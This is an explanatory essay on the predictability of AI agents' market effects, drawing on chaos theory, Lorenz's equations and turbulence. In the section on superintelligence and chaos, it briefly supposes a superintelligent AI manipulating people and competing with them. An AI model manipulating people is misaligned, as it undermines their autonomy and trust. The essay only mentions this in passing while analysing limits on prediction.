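# Are the Effects of Deploying AI Agents Predictable in Principle?

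## What does "predictable in principle" mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, messages or trades with little supervision. Most current agents run on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. When an agent acts, other agents, people and machines react. The downstream effects of deploying an agent are the consequences that arise through these reactions rather than from the agent's own output. These effects are hard to foresee. One view is that the difficulty is only ignorance, which better data and models and faster computers would remove. Another is that some of the difficulty would remain whatever anyone learned. Meteorologists have debated the same question about the weather since the 1960s and have made more progress on it.

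Purchasing is a convenient test case because firms already use agents for it. Companies can now give an agent a budget and rules and let it buy software on Amazon's cloud marketplace (Shao, 2026, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*). *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing and BP use similar services.

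Suppose a furniture maker deploys fifty purchasing agents to buy cardboard packaging in a market where rival furniture makers and some suppliers also run agents. One of the fifty may overpay, which a test of that agent might catch. The literature survey in *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) notes overspending in simulated consumer markets. Downstream effects involve more steps. The fifty agents move their orders to the cheapest supplier, the rivals' agents follow, that supplier's pricing agent raises its prices, and another supplier loses its customers and closes. If most of the buying agents run on the same model, they may all switch suppliers on the same morning. That would be a correlated response, in which many agents act alike at once because they share models, data or triggers.

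*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes experimental markets in which LLMs played both buyers and expert sellers of "credence goods", such as car repairs, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. In every version of the experiment, a single seller got a much larger share of the trade than in markets with human subjects. Prices mostly fell to between 2.7 and 4.7 units, compared with 5.2 to 5.8 in an earlier experiment with people. Prices matched the human level only when the sellers' instructions made them averse to inequality. A furniture maker could not learn this by testing its own buying agents alone, because other firms write the sellers' instructions.

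To ask whether the effects of releasing the fifty agents are predictable, we have to specify a quantity (the average price of cardboard, say), a tolerance (to within 10 per cent) and a lead time (a week ahead). *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes the first of these in its definition of AI predictability, which concerns how far people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety, for anything from one system with one user to a whole society of systems and users. A forecast horizon is the lead time after which a forecast of a given quantity is no longer accurate to a given tolerance. The cardboard market has many horizons, and the one for the average price to within 10 per cent may be months long while the one for tomorrow's cheapest supplier is a few hours.

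### Four things one may try to forecast

Forecasts also differ in the kind of statement they make about the market:

- a particular event and its date ("supplier B will close in the second week of March");
- a probability ("there is a 20 per cent chance that supplier B closes this year");
- an average or a trend ("prices will fall by about a tenth over the year");
- a bound that will not be crossed ("the fifty agents will never spend more than two million euros in a month").

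A method can succeed at one of these and fail completely at another. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, gives an example in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), a lecture published on the Blog of the APA. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues built an algorithm that estimates whether a defendant will flee or commit a crime if a judge grants release before trial. Courts that followed it could jail as many people as they do now and cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent. The algorithm is therefore useful across a population, but its prediction for a single defendant can be close to a coin toss. Among the defendants it placed in the riskiest 1 per cent and whom judges released anyway, 56.3 per cent failed to return to court.

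Sunstein's lecture also covers an experiment by Matthew Salganik, Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds that comes closer to the cardboard market, because the participants reacted to each other. About 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 real but unknown songs and download them. Half of the visitors chose alone. The experimenters split the other half at random into eight groups and showed each visitor how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Almost any song could end up a hit in one group and a flop in another, depending on what the first few visitors happened to like. But the favourites of the people who chose alone rarely did very badly, and the songs they liked least rarely did very well. Nobody could have forecast a middling song's exact rank in one group, though someone who had watched the other seven could have estimated the probability of each rank reasonably well.

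The furniture maker can't watch seven other groups, because its market runs only once. Without relevant frequencies or a trustworthy model, a probability forecast may have no basis. Sunstein's *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* discusses this problem, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities, or even ranges of probabilities.

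Averages and trends are often easier to predict than individual outcomes. In 1974, the economist Friedrich Hayek drew a related distinction between predicting broad patterns and predicting particular points (Stover, 2019).

A firm can sometimes make a bound true instead of forecasting it. If the payment system rejects every order above the budget, the agents' spending stays under the budget whatever the market does. This guarantee covers only the firm's own spending, not downstream effects such as a doubling of the price of cardboard for everyone. Where nobody can impose a cap, the nearest substitute is a judgement that something is extremely unlikely. The economist Timur Kuran argued that revolutions are unpredictable by nature, because people hide their preferences and nobody can observe how many others must join before a given person would. According to Sunstein, Kuran still allowed that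 one might learn something about when a revolution is extremely unlikely.

### Determinism is not predictability

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and could analyse all of this. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for such an intellect, and that it would see the future as clearly as the past.

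The passage states determinism, the view that the present state of the world and the laws of nature together fix a single future. Predictability also requires that someone inside the world can work out that future before it happens. Laplace imagined an intellect with a perfect measurement of the present, the exact laws and unlimited power of calculation. It also stands outside the world, so its forecasts disturb nothing. An analyst at the furniture company has none of these advantages. She measures the market with small errors, which may grow through sensitive dependence, where a tiny difference between two starting states becomes a large difference later. Her model of the rivals' agents is rough. If her simulation runs more slowly than the market, it produces each forecast after the event. And if suppliers read her forecast, they may act on it, which makes it a reflexive forecast, one that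 changes the behaviour it describes.

Forecasting can therefore be hopeless even if determinism is true, and excellent even if it is false. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, for example, nothing in the present determines when a given radium atom will decay, yet physicists can predict very precisely what fraction of a gram will decay in a year.

Appeals to human freedom or creativity settle less than one might expect about whether agents' effects are predictable. *The Un-Modeled World* (2025), an essay on law and machine learning, adopts Henri Bergson's thesis that truly spontaneous action exists. It concludes that unplanned innovations rule out perfect predictability, however many experiments a machine runs. That may be right, but assessing the risks of purchasing agents doesn't require perfect prediction, and we can't use the argument to work out how far ahead the price of cardboard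 can be forecast to within 10 per cent. Readers who reject Bergson's premise can also reject the argument. A forecast limit that holds even in a fully deterministic world would be a much stronger result.

### Limits that move and limits that stay

A practical limit is a forecast horizon that better data, forecasting models or computing would extend. For example, the furniture maker does not know which models its rivals' agents run on or what instructions they follow. The rivals do know, so an agreement or a regulator's order to share this information would probably lengthen some of the horizons at modest cost. An intrinsic limit is a forecast horizon that remains however good the data, forecasting models and computing become.

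In an awkward middle case, forecasts can be extended indefinitely, but each extension requires much more accurate data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasts of which supplier will be cheapest are reliable for 3 days, and that every tenfold gain in the accuracy of the starting data adds another 3. Forecasts then have no fixed limit, but a 30-day forecast would require data a billion times as accurate. If instead the first tenfold gain adds 3 days, the next 1.5, the next 0.75, and so on, the gains never total more than 6 days, so no improvement in the data would make a forecast for day 10 reliable.

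Either side could cite the billionfold case as support, because the 30-day forecast is possible in principle but nobody will ever make it. Counting such cases separately at least keeps the dispute from depending on what "in principle" means.

The claim that unforeseen effects are only a matter of ignorance has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, every failure to foresee a downstream effect is due to missing knowledge, so for any quantity, tolerance and lead time, some improvement in data, models and computing would make the forecast possible. A single well-established intrinsic limit is enough to refute this. In the weak form, most failures are due to missing knowledge. This can be true however many intrinsic limits there are, provided that ordinary ignorance, such as nobody asking what the rivals were running, accounts for most of what goes wrong. In both forms, the knowledge has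 to be available when the forecast is made. Otherwise the claim is trivial, because reading about a bankruptcy after it happened would count as predicting it.

### Sunstein's version

Sunstein (2024) argues in *The AI Calculation Debate* that AI will continue to fail to predict complex social outcomes, and that the reason lies "not in randomness, but in an absence of adequate data". He says AI could not have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency in 2008, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation, because too many factors played a part and too much depended on social interactions. His title alludes to the socialist calculation debate, in which Hayek and others argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge scattered among a country's buyers and sellers. Sunstein considers the two debates the same in important respects.

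Sunstein says that the obstacle is not one of principle, at least for simple cases. In Liberties' *What AI Cannot Do, Not Now, Not Ever*, he writes that anyone who knew everything relevant to a coin flip could call it correctly. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, an account of the 2024 paper, reports that he concedes the same for complex systems, which AI might predict if it were to "know everything about everything". Sunstein thus agrees with the strong claim that the obstacle is missing knowledge, but denies that it can be overcome.

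His other writings are less clear-cut. In the Blog of the APA lecture, he blames both a lack of data and, "in a sense", the "intrinsic unpredictability of human affairs". Where social interactions decide the outcome, he says, the relevant data are not available in advance, so accurate prediction is impossible now and will remain so. He is more cautious in the abstract of *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), where he leaves open how far additional data might reduce the limitations but adds that calculation in advance cannot meet some of the challenges.

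"Not available in advance" covers two different situations. Sometimes the data exist and the forecaster lacks them. Hayek's followers have a point about human buyers, since, as Stover argues, a shopper's plan leaves no record and only the purchase shows up as data. The point is weaker for AI agents, whose instructions and model parameters are files that somebody could copy and inspect if their owners allowed it. In other cases the decisive event has not yet happened. Sunstein's example, in a talk covered by Harvard Law School's *What AI's good at and what it's not*, is Connie Converse, a singer-songwriter who vanished in 1974, almost unrecognised. Decades later a New York radio station happened to play one of her songs, a student who heard of it traced her brother, and an album, a newspaper article and a book followed. No dataset from the year before contained that broadcast. In Laplace's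 world, the state of things in that earlier year already fixed it, so the forecaster lacked a mass of very detailed facts about the world at the time. The dispute depends on whether ever more detailed facts would have allowed ever earlier forecasts, which the word "data" leaves open.

Sunstein's evidence doesn't settle the point either. He cites a challenge in which 160 research teams applied machine learning to years of data on families with unmarried parents and predicted how the families would fare the following year. According to The Regulatory Review, he describes the models as "only slightly better" than chance. A poor score on one dataset, even a rich one, doesn't show whether the limit is one of principle or practice. To find out, someone would have to keep adding data and see whether the scores rise.

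According to the Review, Sunstein does allow that a powerful AI with a rich enough dataset might in principle give an accurate range for the probability of an outcome, even in a complex system. These ranges may narrow as AI improves, but he insists that for some problems they will not narrow meaningfully. An accurate range is not necessarily useful, since "between 0 and 100 per cent" is never wrong. If the furniture maker learns that supplier B has a 5 to 10 per cent chance of closing, it can decide whether a second supplier is worth the cost. A range of 5 to 80 per cent would not help it decide. The claim that some ranges will not narrow meaningfully also fits poorly with the rest of Sunstein's position. If missing data were the only problem, more data should keep narrowing the range. Either he means only that nobody will ever collect enough data, or he has described an intrinsic limit.

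### What would count as evidence

A forecast horizon that keeps extending as data, models and computing improve supports the missing-knowledge view, while one that stops extending despite further improvements supports the opposing view. The quantity being forecast and the error tolerance have to stay the same, because accepting a vaguer forecast can also lengthen the horizon.

Track records alone can mislead in either direction. A forecast horizon may stall because forecasters are improving the wrong thing, for instance buying finer price data when they lack the rivals' instructions. A horizon that has grown for forty years may be close to its limit. A convincing case for an intrinsic limit therefore needs either a theory of why the horizon must stop growing or an experiment that reduces the starting error far below what is possible in the field.

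Such experiments are easier to run on AI agents than on elections or romantic relationships. An experimenter can copy an entire simulated market, change one opening price in the copy by 1 per cent, and measure how long the two markets stay similar. She can then repeat the run with changes of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent. If the time keeps growing as the change shrinks, better knowledge can extend how far ahead the market is predictable, though getting that knowledge may be impractical. If the time levels off, the simulated market has an intrinsic limit on prediction. Applying the result to a real market is a large further step. For example, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* deliberately leaves out the approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off that surround purchasing agents in actual firms, and any of these could lengthen or shorten the prediction horizon.

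## How do small errors limit forecasts in a chaotic system?

Around 1960 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, ran an experiment of this kind by accident. He wanted a closer look at one stretch of weather simulated by his simplified, twelve-variable model of the atmosphere, so he stopped the computer, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and started it again. *Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) reprints his account of what followed. When he came back from coffee an hour later, the computer had simulated about two months of weather, and the new numbers looked nothing like the old ones. The two runs had agreed at first, then differed by one unit in the last decimal place, then by several, and the differences had kept doubling about every four simulated days. The runs differed only because the printout had rounded the numbers to three decimal places, while the machine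 calculated with more. At that rate, an error doubles fifteen times in two months, which multiplies it by about 33,000.

### Lorenz's three equations

Lorenz then looked for the simplest model that behaved this way. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, settled on three equations for a layer of fluid with a warm bottom and a cool top, in which warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks:

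- dX/dt = σ(Y − X)
- dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ
- dZ/dt = XY − bZ

The left side of each equation is a rate of change. X is the strength of the circulation, and its sign gives the direction the fluid turns. Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking fluid. Z measures how far the temperature departs from a straight-line decrease from bottom to top.

In the first equation, X moves towards Y because the temperature difference drives the circulation. In the second, the circulation builds up the temperature difference by carrying warm fluid upwards (rX), while the difference fades by itself (−Y) and shrinks as the vertical profile becomes distorted (−XZ). In the third, the circulation distorts the profile (XY) and the distortion fades (−bZ). Lorenz set σ to 10, b to 8/3 and r, the strength of the heating, to 28. With these values of σ and b, steady circulation becomes unstable once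 r exceeds about 24.74.

The equations contain no randomness, and the heating is constant. But when Lorenz ran the equations, the three variables circled one state of steady circulation in slowly growing loops, then crossed over to circle the opposite state. After that, they switched between the two at irregular intervals, sometimes after one loop and sometimes after three or more.

Lorenz also gave a general reason why such a system must be sensitive to small differences in its starting state. Its variables stay within fixed bounds, so it eventually comes very close to a state it has already been in. If nearby states stayed close together, the second visit would lead to almost the same future as the first, and the system would keep repeating itself. In a bounded system that never settles into repetition, nearby states must therefore move apart. Lorenz concluded that if the atmosphere is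 such a system, nobody can predict its sufficiently distant future by any method without exact knowledge of the present. He did not establish how distant that is, and wrote that for the real atmosphere it could be "a few days or a few centuries".

### The horizon formula

The forecast horizon implied by Lorenz's result depends on how fast errors grow. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical courses of a system separate. A gap that starts at δ becomes roughly δ × e^(λt) after time t, as long as it stays small. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks. A positive λ in a system that stays within bounds is the usual sign of chaos.

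A forecast fails when the gap between the forecast and the real course reaches the tolerance, Δ. At the horizon T, therefore, Δ = δ × e^(λT). Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ).

*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) derives the horizon in the same way. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time in which an error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72.

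For Lorenz's equations with his constants, λ is about 0.906 (*Lyapunov Exponent Spectrum Software* lists it as 0.90563), so the Lyapunov time is about 1.1 of the model's time units. An error doubles about every 0.77 units, or roughly once per loop. X swings between about −20 and 20, which makes a tolerance of 10 fairly generous. With that tolerance the formula gives these horizons:

| Initial error | Horizon (time units) |
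|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.2 |
| 0.000001 | 17.8 |
| 0.000000001 | 25.4 |
| 0.000000000001 | 33.0 |

Each row requires a starting measurement a thousand times as accurate as the one above and adds the same 7.6 time units to the forecast. Lorenz's system therefore behaves like the middle case in the cardboard example, except that each tenfold gain in accuracy adds about 2.5 time units instead of three days. Accepting a looser forecast helps just as little, since a tenfold larger tolerance also adds about 2.5 units. As *Predictability* points out, the horizon depends mainly on λ and only very weakly on the initial error and the tolerance. A forecaster can't improve λ, because it is a property of the system.

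Kehlet and Logg (2013), in *Quantifying the computability of the Lorenz system*, followed one solution to time 1000 using 420-digit arithmetic. By then an error in the starting values would have grown by a factor of about 10^388. They found that each extra digit extends the reliable part of the solution by about 2.5 time units, as the formula predicts. *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaos of Lorenz equation* (2013) reports a run to time 10,000, which used 4,180-digit arithmetic and took about 221 hours on 1,200 processors of a Chinese supercomputer. *A Self-Adaptive Algorithm of the Clean Numerical Simulation (CNS) for Chaos* (2023) acknowledges that hardly anyone would use such precision in practice, but treats the run as direct evidence that a solution can stay reliable for that long.

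Measuring the starting state is a bigger problem than computing the forecast. A horizon ten times as long took about ten times as many digits, and computers can calculate with that many. But Kehlet and Logg could set their system's starting state to exactly (1, 0, 0), whereas anyone forecasting a real fluid has to measure it, and each extra digit requires an instrument ten times as precise. Physicists have measured very few quantities to fifteen digits, and even an initial error of 10^−15 would give a horizon of only about 41 time units.

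Forecasts made with machine learning have the same limit. *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (2025) covers programs that learn a system's behaviour from noise-free data. Even when a program reproduces the dynamics well, its forecast error grows by roughly a factor of e in each Lyapunov time.

Sunstein's diagnosis of inadequate data is therefore correct in principle for Lorenz's equations, because some finite initial accuracy would be enough for a forecast at any lead time. But a forecast for time 100 would require an initial error of about 10^−38, and nobody will ever measure a fluid that accurately.

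### Pinball and the floor under precision

The formula sets no fixed limit on forecasts only because it lets δ shrink forever, which is impossible in the physical world. Heninger (2023) works out what this means for a simple machine in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a study for the research group AI Impacts.

In one example, three round disks sit at the top of a pinball table, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and at least 5 centimetres from the others. There is no friction, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. Suppose two balls travel on parallel paths a tiny distance of d centimetres apart. They hit a disk at slightly different points, where the directions its edge faces differ by at least d/2 radians. The bounce doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least d radians to each other. After travelling 5 centimetres, they are at least 5d centimetres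 apart. After the next bounce, the gap grows at least fivefold again over the same distance.

If each bounce multiplies the gap between two balls by five, twelve bounces multiply it by 5^12, or about 244 million. A gap the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it. In the horizon formula, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows a forecast of about three bounces, and making it a million times as accurate extends the forecast to twelve.

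Heninger argues that no intelligence could predict more than twelve bounces, however good its instruments, because nobody can fix the ball's starting position more finely than an atom's width. He bases this on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which narrowing the range of an object's possible positions widens the range of its possible velocities. But he asserts the atomic figure without calculating it for the ball, and it is far too large for something so heavy. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the best compromise between the two uncertainties is around 10^−17 metres, more than ten million times smaller than an atom. Correcting the figure raises the quantum limit only from 12 bounces to about 22, so his conclusion largely holds. The change is small because the number of predictable bounces grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

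Heat probably ends the forecast sooner than quantum uncertainty does, because air molecules strike the ball at random and the atoms in the disks vibrate. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) argues that not even a superintelligence could measure and predict such motion. Its argument uses Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that watches the molecules of a gas and opens a gate only for selected ones. With detailed knowledge of their motion, the demon could create a temperature difference without doing any work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. But on the standard solution to this puzzle, the demon must release heat when it clears its memory, so the second law allows such measurements as long as that heat is released. Even so, measuring every molecule near a pinball table is not a realistic way to improve a forecast, and quantum uncertainty would still limit it.

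Because δ cannot be reduced below a minimum, the horizon is an intrinsic limit. This refutes the strong form of the missing-knowledge view, at least for the position of a pinball after thirty bounces. But the minimum need not matter for every forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the errors in a forecast of cardboard prices doubled every week. A disturbance of one part in 10^17 would take more than a year to spoil the forecast, and ordinary gaps in the data would spoil it much sooner.

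### Does chaos put a ceiling on intelligence?

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, generalise from examples like pinball to argue that no intelligence can reliably predict a chaotic system beyond a finite time. Such systems amplify small uncertainties, some of which nobody can remove. The limit applies even to a superintelligence, which they define as having unlimited cognitive ability and computing power but still obeying the laws of physics. Because plans depend on predictions, extra intelligence soon brings little extra success in a chaotic domain, which they describe as having a low ceiling. They suggest, for instance, that if chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable, a superintelligence might find people harder to manipulate.

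They qualify their claims by accepting that performance on many tasks could far exceed human ability. They say it is unresolved whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic noise into behaviour, and they add that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic motion that people have missed.

Critics disputed the inference from limits on prediction to limits on planning, and pinball is their best evidence. Heninger reports that professional players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flipper. They keep it away from the disks as much as they can. A player can therefore score very highly without knowing where the ball would be after twelve bounces. The professionals would presumably play the same way if the limit on prediction were 120 bounces.

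A pinball player may also be able to steer the ball. Small pushes have large effects in a chaotic system, so someone who keeps watching it can hold it on a chosen course with small corrections at the right moments. *Chaos in Humans* says the corrections must be of the same sort as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and must come faster than the Lyapunov time. In pinball, that would mean nudging the ball between one bounce and the next.

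The critics also objected that if chaos prevented effective planning, it would have prevented human civilisation. People can't forecast the weather a month ahead, but they build roofs and store grain. An AI system competing with people also only has to outperform them, which it could do without overcoming the physical limits on forecasting.

I think the critics are right about achievement, and Heninger and Johnson are right about prediction.

 

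Someone who only watches the table can't forecast the twenty-fifth bounce, however clever they are, but this doesn't put a general cap on what a player can score. The replies don't rule out ceilings for capable agents, since some tasks leave no way around the chaotic part and no time for corrections. They also don't make the chaotic part easier to forecast. The analyst at the furniture company could find that her agents do well in a market she can't predict, much as professionals do at pinball. But whether supplier B closes depends on what other firms' agents do, which she can mostly only watch.

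### What chaos leaves predictable

Errors in a chaotic system eventually stop growing. According to the formula, an initial error of 0.001 in Lorenz's system grows to 10 after 10.2 time units and to more than 900 five units later. An error of 900 is impossible because X never gets far beyond 20 in either direction. *Prediction Errors and Local Lyapunov Exponents* explains that the error levels off near the size of the region in which the system moves. Lorenz proved that every solution of his equations eventually enters a bounded region and stays there. A forecast that X will remain within certain bounds therefore holds for all time, even though a forecast of X's value fails after a few dozen loops.

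Some details remain predictable for a while too. Lorenz noticed that the circulation reverses after a peak in Z above about 38.5, and that the height of one peak almost exactly determines the height of the next. Someone who had never seen the equations could use this rule to predict the next loop from the height of the last peak alone. But the predictions eventually fail if the rule is applied repeatedly, because each application amplifies the error.

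A simulation can be informative even after it diverges from the real course of events. According to Motter and Campbell, a path computed with rounding errors stays close, for a given period, to the exact path from a slightly different starting point. Lorenz's two printouts were therefore equally good examples of how his model behaves. The long-run statistics of such behaviour are often stable.

λ is also an average, so it doesn't show how much the growth of errors varies. Kehlet and Logg found that errors in Lorenz's system grow very fast at some points along the path and shrink at others. If errors always grew at the fastest possible rate, a calculation with sixteen digits would be reliable for only about 1.1 time units, but it is actually reliable for 40 to 50. *Time-Lagged Recurrence* (2024) maps the variation and finds that short-range predictability is lowest where the path switches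 from one set of loops to the other. A forecaster who knows the current state can therefore sometimes tell whether today's forecast is more reliable than usual.

Any rule of thumb for the forecast horizon assumes a particular ratio of initial error to tolerance. Angelidis and colleagues mention a convention that meaningful predictions end after two or three Lyapunov times. An error grows by a factor of about 20 in three Lyapunov times, so a limit of three fits a forecast whose initial error is about a twentieth of the tolerance. With the initial error of 0.001 in the table above, the forecast stays within tolerance for more than nine Lyapunov times.

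Forecasters of real systems must first estimate λ from data. *Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (2026) surveys such estimates for electricity demand, wind and solar power, and presents the resulting horizon as a limit on any forecasting method. But the limit holds only for a given initial error, which better measurements could reduce. The estimates can also be poor. One study of a rooftop solar installation obtained a λ of about 0.00009, which implies an extremely long horizon. According to the survey, the method may not have been reliable for data that mostly follow the regular cycle of sunlight.

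The horizon formula also assumes that small errors grow at the same average rate, whatever their size. In turbulent fluids, smaller errors may grow faster. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) argues that, in that case, shrinking the initial error may not extend the forecast horizon beyond a fixed limit.

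## Can a forecast limit remain however small the first error?

Lorenz proposed such a limit in 1969, in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*. He suggested that in some fluids two almost identical states soon differ as much as two states picked at random, and that the time this takes "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, quote this passage and point out that it contradicts the horizon formula for ordinary chaos, in which a smaller initial error always gives a longer horizon.

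These fluids contain eddies, or swirls, of many sizes. In air they range from storm systems hundreds of kilometres wide down to whirls of a few millimetres. Suppose a forecaster measures every eddy correctly except the smallest ones. Small eddies turn over quickly, so the forecast of the smallest soon becomes worthless. By then they have pushed the eddies twice their size off their predicted course, and the error spreads to larger and larger eddies until it reaches the largest. If better instruments let the forecaster measure the smallest eddies too, the error starts among even smaller ones. It then reaches the largest eddies only slightly later, because those smaller eddies turn over even faster.

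The term "butterfly effect" originally meant a forecast limit that remains however small the first error, and only later came to mean ordinary chaos, according to *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (Ortiz, Campolina and Mailybaev, 2025). Palmer calls Lorenz's 1969 result the "real butterfly effect" to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

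### Adding up the turnover times

An eddy's turnover time is roughly its width divided by the speed of the fluid in it. The delays add up to a fixed limit only if turnover times shrink fast enough with size. Physicists work this out from the energy spectrum, E(k), which describes how a flow's kinetic energy is spread over eddies of different wavenumbers k. The wavenumber doubles whenever the width halves. In strong three-dimensional turbulence, E(k) falls roughly as k^(−5/3), and the turnover time follows from that:

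- The energy of the eddies near wavenumber k is about k × E(k), which falls as k^(−2/3). Energy is proportional to the square of speed, so speed falls as k^(−1/3).
- Width falls as k^(−1). Width divided by speed therefore falls as k^(−2/3).
- Halving the width multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

If the error needs about one turnover time for each step, it overwhelms the largest eddies, whose turnover time is τ, after

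T ≈ τ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ.

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum. *Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (Mailybaev and Moriconi, 2026) gives the general formula for this sum, τ / (1 − 2^(h−1)), for flows in which speed is proportional to width raised to the power h. The calculation above uses h = 1/3.

With a steeper spectrum, k^(−3), speed falls as k^(−1), just as width does, so eddies of every size take equally long to turn over. Each halving then adds a full τ, so the sum has no limit. Flows confined to two dimensions typically have such a spectrum at small scales. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* therefore excludes two-dimensional equations from the result.

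The table gives the sum for errors that start in eddies of different widths.

| Width of the eddies where the error starts (largest = 1) | Horizon with k^(−5/3) | Horizon with k^(−3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00τ | 1τ |
| 1/2 | 1.63τ | 2τ |
| 1/32 | 2.53τ | 6τ |
| 1/1,024 | 2.69τ | 11τ |
| about 1/1,000,000 | 2.70τ | 21τ |

The values in the right-hand column grow steadily, as the forecast horizon does for Lorenz's three equations. In the middle column, a forecaster who already measures eddies 1/32 as wide as the largest gains only 0.17τ by measuring eddies a millionth as wide as the largest. The figure of 2.7 is rough, because each step might take half a turnover time or two turnover times. Either would change the size of the limit, but there would still be a limit.

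Valadão and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the size of the error. In turbulence, the growth rate is not a constant λ but proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the error in the fluid's speed, so smaller errors grow faster. The horizon becomes

T ≈ τ × (Δ² − δ²) / U²,

where Δ is the tolerance, δ is now the initial error and U is the speed of the largest eddies. Suppose the tolerance is half of U. An initial error of a tenth of U gives a horizon of 0.24τ, and shrinking that error towards zero raises it only to 0.25τ. Unlike in ordinary chaos, accepting a looser forecast helps much more, because doubling the tolerance roughly quadruples the horizon.

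### How deterministic equations can leave the future open

In ordinary chaos, a perfectly known starting state has exactly one possible future, but in a turbulent flow without viscosity (a fluid's internal friction), it can have more than one.

Take two specks of dust that start a distance δ apart. In a smooth flow, the difference in fluid speed between them is proportional to their distance r, so they separate exponentially, as in ordinary chaos. If δ is zero, they stay together. In a flow with the k^(−5/3) spectrum, the difference in speed is proportional to the cube root of r, which is much larger than r itself when r is tiny. Mathematicians call such a flow rough. In suitable units dr/dt = r^(1/3), which has the solution

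r = (δ^(2/3) + 2t/3)^(3/2).

At time 10, specks that started 0.001 apart are 17.25 units apart, and specks that started a billionth of a unit apart are 17.21 units apart. The formula still gives 17.21 when δ is zero. But two specks that never separate also satisfy the equation, since r = 0 makes both sides zero. The equation is therefore deterministic in form but allows specks that start at the same point either to separate or to stay together. The separation it describes is realistic, since Lewis Fry Richardson found growth of this kind in 1926 in data on balloons drifting through turbulent air.

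A little random jostling makes the specks separate, along a different path each time, and the range of outcomes stays wide even as the jostling shrinks to nothing. This persistent randomness in a flow's later course is called spontaneous stochasticity. Viscosity has to shrink to nothing as well, because it smooths the flow at the smallest scales. According to Valadão and colleagues, the specks stay together if the jostling disappears much faster than the viscosity.

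The motion of the fluid itself may have the same property. The Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, have infinitely many solutions for some rough starting flows. This alone doesn't show that tiny disturbances would select among the solutions with definite probabilities.

Mailybaev and Moriconi describe a model in which mathematicians have proved that a forecast limit remains however small the first error. The model is a ladder of variables, each updating twice as often as the one above it. At each update, a variable adds the value of the one below to its own, and a fixed rule then stretches and folds the result. Noise enters only at the bottom, so it moves to ever smaller scales as the ladder grows longer. The top variable's first update remains exactly predictable, but its second approaches complete randomness, with every value equally likely, however weak the noise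 is. Even a forecaster who knows every starting value exactly can therefore predict the top variable only one time step ahead.

### Can moving molecules make the wind unpredictable?

Air always contains some noise because its molecules move at random. In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) investigated whether this thermal noise alone could make the largest eddies unpredictable, using values typical of the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere. Their equations add the noise to the usual description of a fluid. Its strength is about 3 × 10^(−39) in units set by the largest eddies, which seems small enough to leave out.

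Nobody can simulate these equations in full for so much air. The Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's momentum with its viscosity, is about 200 million in that layer, while the best simulations with thermal noise had reached about 500. Bandak and colleagues therefore combined theoretical estimates with a shell model, which simplifies the flow by representing all eddies of one size with a single complex number. Each size is half the previous one, and only nearby sizes interact. They ran the model many times from the same starting state, with different random noise in each run.

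The runs differed only because of noise. The spread between them did not shrink when Bandak and colleagues raised the Reynolds number almost a hundredfold, even though this weakened the noise. At the eddy size they examined, the spread was 10,000 to 100,000 times as large as what thermal noise produces directly at that size. Nearly all of it had come from smaller eddies, as Lorenz had described.

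Eddies wider than about 10 centimetres stayed predictable for about 3.4 turnover times, however strong the noise was. With the values used for the atmosphere, that is about two seconds for a 10-centimetre eddy and 17 minutes for one a kilometre wide.

The probabilities were predictable. Two different kinds of noise led to the same distribution of speeds, and the runs reached it within a finite time. Someone forecasting such a flow could therefore give reliable odds soon after they can no longer predict its course. Ordinary chaos also has stable statistics, but only in the long run.

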